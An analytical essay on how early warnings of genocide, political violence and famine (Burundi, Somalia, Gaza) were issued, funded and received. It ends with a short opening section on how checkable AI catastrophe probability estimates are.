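In April 2015 Burundi's ruling party nominated President Pierre Nkurunziza for a third term, which his opponents said the constitution forbade. Police fired on protesters, and in May a group of officers attempted a coup. In November the president of the Senate told local officials to be ready to "work", a word that organisers of the Rwandan genocide had used for killing Tutsi. Diplomats, journalists and UN officials began to ask whether Burundi would be the next Rwanda.

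No genocide followed. By early 2016 the UN had counted more than 400 deaths, and later estimates exceed 1,000. About 400,000 people eventually fled the country. In 2017 UN investigators said they had reasonable grounds to believe that crimes against humanity had taken place.

Someone who had heard a warning of genocide in Burundi could fairly call it a false alarm, but a warning of serious political violence would count as correct. Participants in the German foreign ministry's October 2016 workshop took the second view. They treated Burundi as a massive escalation of violence and looked for chances that governments had missed to prevent it.

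Foreign pressure may also have prevented something worse. In December 2015 the African Union authorised a force of 5,000 soldiers to protect civilians, but Burundi's government refused to admit them and African leaders dropped the plan at the end of January. The threat of intervention might have restrained the government for a few weeks, but it can't explain why no genocide followed in later years. Burundi's own institutions are a better explanation. After its civil war the country had divided army posts equally between Hutu and Tutsi, and both groups had members in the opposition, so the conflict didn't split neatly along ethnic lines. If this is the main reason there was no genocide, the warning was mostly a false alarm, though not a foolish one given what the Senate president had said.

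The comparison with Rwanda drew attention, but it also caused part of the dispute, because a thousand deaths fell far short of what happened there. PeaceLab recommends describing several possible outcomes and explaining how each would differ from the country's normal level of violence. Analysts could have given separate probabilities for outcomes such as a thousand deaths, a civil war and a genocide, so that governments could check each forecast.

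### Why early-warning bodies closed

The UN created an Office for Research and the Collection of Information in 1987, partly to give early warning of conflicts, but abolished it in a reorganisation in 1992. Adelman and Suhrke point out that in 1994 the UN had no specialised unit that could analyse the reports from Rwanda and turn them into options for the secretary-general. According to Brante and colleagues, the European Commission's unit for forward studies in foreign policy also seems to have disappeared when the EU set up its diplomatic service.

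The peace institute swisspeace started an early-warning programme called FAST in 1998. Local correspondents recorded cooperative and hostile events, and analysts used the data to follow tensions in countries across Africa, Asia and the Balkans. The programme ended in 2008, after the Swiss development agency, its main funder, withdrew support. There is no clear sign that inaccurate forecasts were the reason. It isn't clear that anyone had measured their accuracy, and if no one had, a good record could hardly have saved the programme.

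The American cuts since 2025 were much larger. In March of that year the Trump administration took control of USIP and dismissed most of its staff, leading to a long court fight. In July, as part of a general reorganisation, the State Department closed its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which had helped coordinate the government's warnings of mass atrocities. In August the director of national intelligence announced the closure of the group that wrote the government's long-range *Global Trends* forecasts and accused it of pursuing a partisan agenda. That complaint was about bias, and the administration was also closing aid and research programmes that made no forecasts, so missed predictions are an unlikely explanation for the cuts as a whole.

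Poor results don't reliably close a forecasting project either. VIEWS, the conflict-forecasting project, continued after the disappointing results of its first competition. Accuracy could still matter indirectly, because officials who find a service useful may defend its budget. But FAST ended because one funder changed its priorities. The International Crisis Group takes money from many governments, foundations and private donors, so it can survive losing one.

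## When famine warnings bring money and when they do not

European governments doubted the American warning about Ukraine partly because they could not check the evidence. In 2010 and 2011, donors were warned that Somalia was in danger by analysts they paid for themselves, yet their funding stayed flat for eleven months. Similar warnings about Somalia in 2017 and 2022 brought hundreds of millions of dollars within a few months. The quality of the forecasts can't explain much of that difference.

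### Eleven months of warnings

Two groups of analysts, FEWS NET and a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization called FSNAU, were watching Somalia. Nur, Busili and colleagues give a chronology from inside FSNAU in *2011 famine in South Somalia*. In August 2010, after unusually good rains, both groups warned that the next rainy season could be poor because of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa. In November FEWS NET advised helping farmers and herders before the drought hurt them. By January the crops had failed. Bailey (2012) reports in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a study for the research institute Chatham House, that the two groups issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings before the UN declared famine.

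The most important alert, FEWS NET's *East Africa Food Security Alert* of 15 March 2011, forecast that the coming rains would reach 60–80% of their average. It warned that if they fell below 50%, "localized famine conditions" were possible in parts of southern Somalia, where more than a quarter of young children were already acutely malnourished. It called existing aid inadequate. By May the worst case was happening. On 20 July the UN declared famine in two areas, and it added four more over the next two months.

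FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) slightly overstates the March alert by calling it "a specific Famine warning". The alert mentioned famine only as part of a worst case and gave no probability, so a donor could fairly have concluded that FEWS NET didn't expect one. The analysts had also been too optimistic that winter. FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Outlook April to September 2011* (2011) found conditions in April worse than they had anticipated in January. But doubt about famine was a poor reason to send nothing extra. The March alert asked for large-scale emergency aid whatever the rains did, because even average rains would leave the region in crisis until at least May or June.

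Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, used about 200 household surveys and a statistical model to estimate that 258,000 more people than normal died between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 children under five. The estimate depends on the assumed normal death rate, and a baseline that the researchers trusted less lowers it to 143,000. Deaths began to rise in October 2010 and passed 20,000 a month above normal in May 2011, two months before the famine declaration. The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia admitted in UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) that "we could have done more before famine was declared".

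### What held the money back

Al Shabaab, an Islamist group that the United States listed as a terrorist organisation, governed the worst-hit areas. Aid workers whose supplies ended up with al Shabaab risked up to 15 years in an American prison. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al Shabaab then banned it from returning.

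In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, Seal and Bailey (2013) argue that aid agencies need five things to respond to a warning in time: a presence in the area, access to the people in need, enough staff and supplies, money, and protection from prosecution. In Somalia they were short of all five, and a better forecast would not have provided any of them. But Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and some Islamic charities were still working in al Shabaab's territory, so earlier money could have done some good.

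Bailey adds that donors had become used to bad news from Somalia. Malnutrition in many areas was above the emergency threshold every year, and one aid worker told him that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". As with the earlier massacres in Rwanda, the previous alarms had been true, but they made it hard to recognise a much worse year.

The aid agencies didn't press donors very hard either. They could have increased their joint appeal for money in early 2011, but donors had covered only 35% of the existing appeal, and one interviewee said that launching a bigger one "would have looked ridiculous". The official statement of Somalia's needs therefore stayed the same while the forecasts got worse.

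### Why waiting is safer for an official

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning services. He concluded that delay is usually the safe choice for the official who decides whether to release money, even when it is bad for everyone else.

| | A famine was coming | No famine was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Official pays early** | Nobody can prove that the money prevented it | The money looks wasted, and the decision is easy to trace |
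| **Official waits** | All the donors share the blame, and the official can still pay for a visible rescue | Nobody notices |

One aid worker said of donor officials, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." Television coverage can push officials to spend, but only once people are visibly starving. Another interviewee remembered a minister's office calling during a televised emergency to demand "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But before the 2010 food crisis in Niger, a charity struggled to get a reporter to go there because there were no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film. A second report, *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey 2013), called delay "often a politically rational strategy" for governments too.

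Donors also wanted a different kind of forecast. One donor told Bailey that a February 2011 warning about the rains was "not useful to unlock resources", and a forecaster complained that donors cared only about total deaths. Bailey therefore wants forecasters to predict how much malnutrition and how many deaths will occur if no one acts early. Officials who do act could then claim success if the actual figures were lower. The idea is sensible, but malnutrition and deaths are much harder to forecast than rain or food prices.

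The financial case for acting early looks strong. A study for the British aid department estimated the cost of responding to one drought in two places:

- In Wajir, Kenya, early action would cost $85 million and a late emergency response $257 million.
- In southern Ethiopia, early action would cost $209 million and a late response $1,614 million.

Bailey infers that, for each real crisis, donors could afford to act early by mistake three times in Wajir and eight times in southern Ethiopia. These numbers are slightly too high, because donors must also pay for the early action that is needed. By the cost-loss rule, acting early saves money if the chance of a crisis is above 33% in Wajir or 13% in southern Ethiopia, so donors would break even if 67% of alarms in Wajir and 87% in southern Ethiopia were false. This calculation is optimistic in treating early action as a full replacement for the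 late response, but it also leaves out the value of the lives saved.

Career incentives can't be the whole explanation for what happened in 2011, because officials with much the same incentives paid early six years later.

### Somalia in 2017 and 2022

In January 2017 analysts projected famine in Somalia. Donors provided $570 million in the four months from January, compared with $202 million in the previous four, and much of the increase came from Britain. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* describes a "No Regret" approach, in which donors relied on the judgement of their field offices instead of waiting for a famine declaration. They acted more quickly partly because they remembered 2011, when they had ignored an accurate warning.

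In April 2022, during Somalia's worst drought in 40 years, analysts warned of a risk of famine. In August they projected famine for October to December in two districts, Baidoa and Burhakaba, and among displaced people in Baidoa. Humanitarian funding for Somalia more than doubled that year to about $2.4 billion, and the United States gave the most. In *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia*, Steets, Sagmeister and colleagues (2025) judged the warnings high quality but found that the extra money took too long to arrive.

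Neither drought pushed any area over the famine thresholds. The Famine Review Committee attributed the 2022 outcome to more aid, a milder drought than predicted, and steadier prices for most goods. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed, and Steets and colleagues did not try. Food aid in Baidoa reached 43% of the people it was meant for in the second quarter of 2022 and 94% in the fourth. In Burhakaba it rose from 6% in the first quarter to 105% in the fourth, which suggests that a lot of aid reached the district but that the exact numbers are unreliable. Most of the Somalis the evaluators consulted believed that more people would have fled or died without aid.

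The 2022 projection was therefore probably a mixture of an averted disaster and a forecast that was too gloomy about the weather. Aid expanded in the right districts at the right time, so it would be strange if it had made no difference. It is also possible that the milder drought alone would have kept Baidoa just below the thresholds. (The evaluation's funders included WFP and other UN agencies that had delivered the aid.)

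Many people died even when drought did not lead to famine. Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, estimate 79,600 excess deaths in the 2017–19 drought and 71,100 from January 2022 to June 2024. The second figure could be anywhere from 28,200 to 125,100. Both estimates are far below the 258,000 deaths estimated for 2010–12, although the methods and the droughts differed. In December 2022 the IPC warned that worse outcomes were "only temporarily averted", as The Irish Times' *Somalia in crisis but not yet at famine levels* (2022) reported.

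The forecasters seem to have lost little standing when the projected famines did not occur. Aid workers generally cite 2017 as a success. In late 2022 the public criticism was mostly that the IPC was too slow to declare famine. The New York Times reported that some experts thought the system for making the judgement was broken, and senior aid officials argued that slow declarations led to deaths. The forecasters probably kept their standing partly because Somalia was obviously in crisis and aid agencies had a strong incentive to say their work had prevented something worse. But nobody seems to have surveyed donors on whether they trusted the next projection less. Some aid workers told Steets and colleagues that they doubted the official numbers of people in need. Funding for Somalia fell by nearly half in 2023, but that may only be because the emergency had eased.

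### What followed sixteen famine statements

Many people who wanted a famine declaration in 2022 believed it would bring in money, as one had in 2011. Daniel Maxwell, Matthew Day and Peter Hailey tested this belief in *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (Feinstein International Center, 2023). For each of 16 statements about famine, they compared the humanitarian money the country received in the four months before the statement with what it received in the month of the statement and the three months after.

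The list includes declarations, projections and risks of famine, along with two other kinds of statement. "Famine likely" means that analysts have evidence on only two of the three thresholds. "People in Phase 5" means that some households are in Catastrophe but the area is not in Famine. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Statement | Country and date | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
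| Famine | Somalia, July 2011 | 94 | 1,028 | +1,000% |
| Famine | South Sudan, February 2017 | 343 | 495 | +45% |
| Famine likely | Nigeria, November 2016 | 214 | 311 | +45% |
| Famine likely | South Sudan (Pibor), December 2020 | 249 | 197 | −21% |
| Projection | Somalia, January 2017 | 202 | 570 | +182% |
| Projection | South Sudan, December 2017 | 286 | 284 | −1% |
| Projection | Somalia, August 2022 | 1,107 | 431 | −61% |
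| Risk of famine | South Sudan, February 2016 | 264 | 541 | +105% |
| Risk of famine | South Sudan, May 2017 | 432 | 400 | −7% |
| Risk of famine | Madagascar, July 2021 | 70 | 47 | −33% |
| Risk of famine | Ethiopia, July 2021 | 737 | 588 | −20% |
| Risk of famine | Somalia, April 2022 | 366 | 1,107 | +202% |
| People in Phase 5 | South Sudan, May 2016 | 455 | 311 | −32% |
| People in Phase 5 | Yemen, November 2017 | 968 | 691 | −29% |
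| People in Phase 5 | Ethiopia, December 2017 | 487 | 296 | −39% |
| People in Phase 5 | Yemen, March 2022 | 342 | 950 | +177% |

Funding rose after only seven of the 16 statements, and the median change was a fall of about 4%. Somalia in 2011 was exceptional. Funding rose modestly after South Sudan's 2017 declaration, and the country's yearly total stayed at about $1.2 billion from 2016 to 2018. Nigeria's statement came four months after the famine it described, when donors had already allocated most of the next year's money.

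The three researchers also conclude that warnings seem to affect funding more than declarations do, but their figures give this much less support. Funding rose after three of the four declarations, if "famine likely" counts as one, but after only three of the eight projections and risk statements. Two of those three warnings were about Somalia. The country may matter more than the type of statement, since funding rose after three of the four statements about Somalia and four of the 12 about everywhere else.

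A before-and-after comparison can't show what donors would have done without the declaration. The US government also eased its restrictions on aid to al Shabaab's territory in July 2011, after months of negotiation, so the declaration can't account for all of the jump in funding. The comparison also counts money that arrived earlier in July, before the declaration, as "after". Donors commit most of their money long before it appears in the records.

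The windows also overlap. The $1,107 million that Somalia received from April to July 2022 makes the April statement look very effective and the August projection look like a failure, but only because donors had already paid by August. USAID added more money after the August projection. Its earlier increase, recorded in May, drew on private messages from FEWS NET going back to late 2021. Those messages may have been the most effective warning, but they are not among the 16 statements.

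National funding totals do not show money moving within a country. Researchers at the Feinstein International Center report that agencies redirected some supplies to Pibor County even while funding for South Sudan as a whole fell. The national fall therefore does not show that the statement about Pibor had no effect, or that the statement caused the fall.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Bailey and many others wanted donors to decide before a crisis when they would release money. In forecast-based finance, a fund and an aid agency agree on a forecast threshold, a plan and a sum of money. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the fund releases the money without another decision. This spares officials the career risk of choosing to spend it and avoids weeks of negotiation.

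In June 2020 the UN's humanitarian office released money this way in Somalia, based on projections of hunger caused by COVID-19, locusts and floods. Seyffer and colleagues describe two triggers that the international Red Cross federation uses for drought in Zimbabwe. The first is a forecast of El Niño or La Niña conditions, and the second is a FEWS NET projection of Phase 4, which releases the money for food. A 2024 Red Cross plan for Somalia likewise requires both a forecast of severe drought and a high enough index of projected hunger. Requiring two forecasts to agree prevents some needless payments, but no money might be released for a famine caused by war or high prices.

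The best-known evaluation is of flood aid in Bangladesh in 2020. The UN planned to get ready if a forecast gave at least a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood on the Jamuna river, and to release the money if a second forecast, five days ahead, put the river at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Both conditions were met that July, and WFP sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. WFP had not chosen the recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Drought unfolds over months, which makes both the forecast and the right time to pay less certain than for a flood.

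An older government programme in Ethiopia provides food and cash to about 7.6 million people. It has a contingency fund worth up to 20% of its budget, and a larger reserve for worse years. According to evaluations that Bailey cites, the programme kept vulnerable households from destitution during the 2011 drought, although the larger reserve was slow to pay out. The World Bank's pandemic insurance was also slow to pay out, so an automatic trigger does not guarantee fast payment.

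A trigger that releases money needlessly still causes a loss. If a fund spends its $10 million on a drought that ends early, the families who received cash are better off and the donors had already given the money away, but people in the next emergency find the fund empty until donors refill it. With insurance, the insurer takes the immediate loss and recovers it through higher premiums. The official who approved the scheme loses very little, which makes early payment possible but also leaves nobody with a strong reason to complain about a badly set threshold.

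The choice of forecaster can change how often a warning releases money. Seyffer and colleagues found that in some Somali districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or worse for 20–30% of months between 2017 and 2025, while the IPC did so for no more than 10%. A trigger based on FEWS NET would have released money much more often. Both services' Phase 4 projections were usually too severe. Agencies that switched to IPC data when FEWS NET went offline in 2025 may have unintentionally made their triggers much less sensitive.

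A trigger could have released money for Somalia in March 2011, four months before the famine declaration. But the money would have had to go through the few organisations still able to work there, because a trigger could not have changed American law or al Shabaab's refusal to let WFP return.

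## How fear of error and pressure from funders change famine warnings

When a phase number can release millions of dollars, aid agencies have a reason to want it higher and some governments a reason to want it lower. Analysts also know they will take the blame for an error in either direction. The IPC tries to keep these pressures out by requiring many organisations to agree on its findings. FEWS NET relies on its own analysts and a single funder.

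### How the IPC reaches a classification

In each country, a technical working group runs the analysis. According to the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), the group's members come from government ministries, UN agencies, charities and universities. The government provides the chair where feasible, and another IPC partner organisation must provide a co-chair. A government is more likely to accept bad news that its own staff helped produce, and donors can be more confident that officials didn't produce the result alone.

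The group works from existing evidence, such as household surveys, food prices and reports of fighting. This evidence often conflicts, and one survey measure may point to Phase 2 while another points to Phase 4. Analysts weigh it all together, considering how reliable each source is and what is normal locally. The IPC calls this "convergence of evidence", and it makes it harder for an agency to pick the indicator that best supports its own appeal for money.

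The analysts typically meet for a week and try to agree on a phase for each area and the number of people in each phase. With a shared figure, donors don't have to choose between rival estimates. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, and an organisation that disagrees can have its minority view passed on to decision-makers. If the dispute is about Phase 4, it can ask for an outside review. An organisation can also use the scale on its own, as FEWS NET does, but must add a disclaimer that its analysis is not based on consensus.

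The IPC calls its analyses fully transparent and tells working groups to provide their worksheets on request. But the groups hold their discussions in private, so an outsider can see the evidence without learning why a group settled on 15% rather than 25%.

Findings of famine go to the Famine Review Committee, which the IPC created in 2014. The word "famine" carries so much political weight that a working group's own assurance may not be enough. According to the IPC, the committee can start work if the working group finds famine or can't agree, if the IPC's global staff are concerned, or if a partner organisation asks. A government therefore can't keep a case from the committee just by blocking agreement in its own country. The committee sends its conclusions to the working group and the government, and the IPC then publishes the report on its website. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief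 History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* argues for also keeping a public record of who took part in each decision.

In late 2020, South Sudan's IPC working group could not agree on how severe hunger was in six counties. The group had put Pibor County in Phase 4. In its *IPC South Sudan Famine Review* (2020), the IPC Famine Review Committee split the county in two because the east lacked the minimum evidence for any classification. It concluded that famine was likely in four districts in the west. The process had broken down so badly that the United States, Britain and the European Union, which fund the IPC, commissioned an independent review at the South Sudanese government's request. The research institute ODI published that review. Outside review produced a famine finding that the working group had not reached, but it could not repair relations within the group.

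### A cluster just below the threshold

Many donors suspect that the IPC overstates hunger. In 2021 the IPC asked a group of American researchers to evaluate its system. Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis, Hope Michelson and Chungmann Kim published the main results in Nature Food in December 2025. Their manuscript, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, describes interviews with more than 20 humanitarian decision-makers and analysts. Interviewees commonly complained that the IPC's population figures were regularly and substantially too high. One donor thought that working groups had an incentive to exaggerate because a larger crisis attracts more money. None of them complained that the IPC was too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

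Aid can make a correct assessment look wrong, Michelson said in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates severity of food insecurity*. So the researchers looked for signs of bias in the assessments themselves.

An area moves from Phase 2 to Phase 3, which calls for urgent action, when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. A working group that wanted money would be tempted to put doubtful areas at or slightly above 20%. The researchers grouped nearly 10,000 assessments, made in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, by the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, using intervals of five percentage points. They fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many assessments would fall in each interval if the threshold had no influence.

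They found the opposite of what the donors suspected. There were 46% more assessments than expected at the 15% step, the last one below the threshold, but 15% fewer at the 25% step and 19% fewer at the 30% step. The shortfall at and above the threshold roughly matched the surplus below it, as if working groups had moved borderline areas down.

Procedure may partly explain this. If analysts first agree that an area belongs in Phase 2 and only then estimate how many people are in crisis, 15% is the highest round number they can choose. But they would still tend to pick the less alarming phase in close cases, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of inflating figures.

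### Where "one in five" comes from

The cluster explains only a small part of the estimated undercount. To examine the rest, Lentz and colleagues used the working groups' survey data, which were available for 1,849 assessments in 15 countries. The surveys measured how varied people's diets were, how often they went hungry, and whether they had sold assets to buy food. Each measure gives a different estimate of the number of people in Phase 3 or worse, and the researchers combined them in two ways.

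| Method | People in Phase 3 or worse |
|---|---|
| Working groups' own figures | 226.9 million |
| Average of the survey measures | 293.1 million |
| Worst survey measure in each area | 488.2 million |

The average is 66.2 million people higher than the working groups' figure, a difference equal to 23% of 293.1 million. The researchers estimate that the cluster below the threshold accounts for about 4.3 million of that difference.

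The average is a reasonable comparison, but it is not necessarily correct. Eating wild plants is ordinary in some places and a sign of desperation in others, and the working group is expected to know which applies. Analysts who correctly discounted a misleading measure would get a lower and more accurate figure than the average. But local knowledge should sometimes raise the figure too, so it probably does not fully explain why undercounting was more common than overcounting in 14 of the 15 countries. Leaving out any single measure also did not change the result.

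The figure based on the worst measure is much weaker, because the highest of several imprecise numbers tends to be too high even when each is right on average. If 20% of people in an area were truly in crisis, and four independent measures each had a typical random error of 10 percentage points, the highest would average about 30%. The researchers justify the method on the principle that anyone hungry by any measure should count, and they treat the result as an upper limit.

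All of these comparisons depend on accurate survey answers. A family that thinks its answers will affect whether it gets food may exaggerate its hunger, and some of the agencies that run the surveys also deliver the food. The study can't detect whether figures were inflated before the working groups met. Working groups may also lower their figures because they expect aid to arrive. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was inconclusive.

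The study is therefore good evidence that the meetings don't generally inflate the numbers, but weaker evidence that the true number of hungry people is at least a fifth higher than the official one. It concerns current hunger, so it doesn't contradict the finding that projections for Somalia ran too high.

The analysts were more cautious when the survey measures disagreed more. They showed no sign of undercounting in Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer. Lentz and colleagues suggest that some analysts may keep figures low because they fear accusations of crying wolf, or because they know donors think the figures are inflated. The researchers couldn't observe the meetings, so this is a guess. If it is right, donors who lower the figures are correcting for inflation that the analysts have already removed. Suppose 100,000 people need food and the analysts record 77,000. A donor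 who assumes that figure is 25% too high will plan for about 62,000.

### The Gaza alert of December 2024

In the spring of 2024, FEWS NET judged that famine was possible, if not likely, in northern Gaza. The Famine Review Committee declined to endorse the analysis, partly because FEWS NET had left out commercial and privately contracted food deliveries. The committee published its reasons that June, so anyone could see what the experts disagreed about.

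The next dispute went differently. It was over an alert that FEWS NET issued on 23 December 2024 about North Gaza, the governorate at the territory's northern end. Israel had blocked nearly all food supplies to besieged areas there for almost 80 days. FEWS NET thought it highly likely that hunger and malnutrition had already passed the famine thresholds, and it expected deaths to pass the famine threshold between January and March unless Israel changed its policy. The alert put the remaining population at 65,000 to 75,000.

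Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, objected publicly the next day. He said only 7,000 to 15,000 civilians remained and called it irresponsible to issue such a report. USAID, which funded FEWS NET, asked it to withdraw the alert. FEWS NET took the alert down and said it expected to publish a new version with updated data in January. Michigan Public (2025) describes this as a retraction "under criticism from the U.S. ambassador".

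Lew had a serious point about the population data. People had been fleeing North Gaza for weeks, so estimates went out of date quickly, and UN staff also had a much lower figure. The famine threshold is 14 deaths a day for a population of 70,000, but about two for a population of 11,000. The same food supply would also provide more than six times as much per person for the smaller population. A funder could reasonably worry that a famine warning based on the wrong population would discredit later warnings.

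But the alert's central claim was that hardly any food was getting in, and a smaller population does little to change that. FEWS NET could have corrected the population figure and kept the rest of the alert, or the two sides could have taken the dispute to the Famine Review Committee. Lew also represented a government that was arming Israel and had a clear interest in avoiding a famine finding. The Biden administration was still in office, so the later hostility to foreign aid can't explain the request.

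The population figure probably did need correcting. But USAID was a funder with a stake in the conclusion, and removing the whole alert at its request was interference even if its staff were worried only about accuracy, because readers could not tell which motive was behind the request. The forecast could not be fairly tested, because the condition attached to it no longer held after a ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and much more food came in.

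### Famine in August, no famine in December

Israel cut off all supplies to Gaza again from early March to mid-May 2025. On 22 August the IPC, with the Famine Review Committee's backing, classified Gaza Governorate as in famine with reasonable evidence. FEWS NET, which had resumed work by then, reached the same conclusion. Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%.

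The 15% threshold applies only to arm measurements. The IPC's 2021 manual already allowed for these, so the accusation that the IPC invented the method for Gaza was wrong. But there was a real technical disagreement behind it. The manual lists the rules for using arm measurements among the decisions the IPC had to make without agreement among experts.

Other critics thought the IPC had taken far too long. *Rethinking current famine classification* points out that around 95% of Gaza's people were in Phase 3 or worse from December 2023 to October 2025, but that the committee held back because it lacked good data on deaths. The 95% alone doesn't establish famine, since Phase 3 begins well short of starvation. The point about deaths is stronger, because deaths rise late and the IPC's threshold is the same everywhere, so they must increase much more to reach it in a population that was healthy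 before a war. The Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* gives the example of the Dutch famine of 1944–45. In the major cities, deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, but that would not have met the current threshold for children under five.

Strict evidence rules help keep the IPC from declaring a famine that isn't happening, but they can also help a government or army delay a famine finding by keeping surveyors out. Accepting clear evidence that two thresholds have been met, and a judgement about the third, makes such delays harder but leads to more disputes like the one over arm measurements.

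In December 2025 the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was in famine, though about 77% of the population was still in Phase 3 or worse. This new classification covered the period after the October ceasefire, when more food was entering, and did not retract the August finding. Israel's foreign ministry nevertheless presented it as an admission that there was no famine in Gaza. Reuters reported in mid-2026 that conditions had improved since the ceasefire but remained fragile.

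Readers can easily confuse a recovery with a correction because the IPC uses the same map and colours for an area that has recovered and an area it previously got wrong. Withdrawing the FEWS NET alert removed a claim about December 2024, while the IPC's change a year later added one about a different period.

### The shutdown and the return

FEWS NET lost its funding in the general freeze on American foreign aid, a month after it withdrew the alert. NPR reported that it was suspended for about six months. Daniel Maxwell, a member of the Famine Review Committee, told CNN that if food aid continued without FEWS NET, the US government would have no good internal way to decide where the aid was most needed.

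The gap was worst in Sudan. The government had suspended its participation in the IPC, and Médecins Sans Frontières had been forced to stop work in Zamzam, a camp in Darfur where the Famine Review Committee had found famine in 2024. The IPC itself didn't depend on USAID money, but many of the charities that supplied its data did. Action Against Hunger told Devex that the USAID cuts were already limiting its support for the IPC and would probably limit its field surveys.

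FEWS NET's return under the State Department was only partial. It stopped reporting on Gaza in the autumn of 2025. In the summer of 2026 it also stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, and the Rockefeller Foundation and former USAID staff were among those who protested this second halt.

In late November 2026, Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* cited six people who said that more than half of FEWS NET's field workers would lose their jobs by the end of the year for lack of money, and that it would stop reporting. State Department officials said they did not intend to close FEWS NET. The report due in December is critical for Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia and Yemen.

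### Whether accuracy mattered

The funding freeze of January 2025 is one of the clearest cases of a warning service losing its money for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. Backer and Billing's study found FEWS NET's forecasts to be 84% accurate, but the order would have applied to FEWS NET regardless of its forecasting record.

Accuracy may have mattered more for what happened afterwards. FEWS NET came back when much of USAID did not, and people who had used its forecasts defended it. Colin Thomas-Jensen, a former national security adviser at USAID, told NPR that in 2024 the agency had used its data to choose which towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should get food by airdrop. But although the protests of August 2026 won a promise of reports, by November there was apparently not enough money to keep the staff who write them.

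Accuracy may even have been a disadvantage for FEWS NET. The United States had cut aid to all three countries that dropped out of its reports in 2026. Reliable reports would have shown what happened after the cuts, so the former USAID official Jeremy Konyndyk suspected a political motive. A shortage of money would also explain the gaps, but Somalia would be an unlikely country to cut first, since FEWS NET has probably covered it more than any other.

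### One funder or many

UN agencies and charities use hunger figures in their own appeals, so they can appear to inflate needs to raise money. The World Hunger Education Service's *In Memoriam* says USAID funded FEWS NET to avoid the appearance of this conflict of interest. Separate funding dealt with one source of bias but left FEWS NET exposed to another, because its funder was a government that had allies and enemies and might want to cut spending.

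The IPC has several funders, so no single donor can shut it down. It is more vulnerable to pressure from the governments of countries facing hunger, which sit in its working groups and can withdraw. Ethiopia expelled the IPC in 2021 after the UN warned of a man-made famine there, according to *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan*. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that a system loses credibility if governments can "put their thumb on the scale".

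The two services are therefore most valuable together. FEWS NET can publish on a country whose government has blocked the IPC, and the IPC can publish findings that the US government would not welcome. But each can make up for the other only if they don't fail at the same time, and in early 2025 a single American decision stopped FEWS NET from publishing and weakened the IPC's data.

Adding funders would reduce the risk of a sudden shutdown, though each new one might also want a say in the findings. Regardless of the number of funders, a rule for handling disputes would have helped in December 2024. A funder could publish its objection beside a warning and ask for an outside review, but the warning would stay up until the review was finished. The Famine Review Committee typically takes two to three weeks, so it could have ruled on the North Gaza alert before the ceasefire began.

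## What AI safety forecasts got right and wrong, and what the errors have cost

A FEWS NET projection specifies an area, a phase of hunger and a period of months, so anyone can check it afterwards. Warnings about AI are seldom that precise, and people who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often lump very different claims together. An estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction, with no deadline, can't fail the way a forecast that AI will reach some ability by 2027 can. Warnings about a particular model, or about how models will behave, are usually easier to test than such an estimate.

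### Catastrophes without deadlines

The best-known numbers are estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10–20%, though he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

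Axios printed all of these without a deadline, but in December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about the next thirty years. A 15% chance spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.5% a year, so the two years since then without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against him. Yampolskiy's figure shows how much the deadline matters. If he meant within ten years, at a constant yearly risk, the risk would be 60% a year, and two years without a catastrophe would shift the odds six-fold towards someone who sees almost no danger. If he meant within a century, the factor would be only 1.2.

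In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. One of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts, about nanotechnology rather than AI, has already proved wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky, when he was about twenty, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.

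### GPT-2 and Mythos

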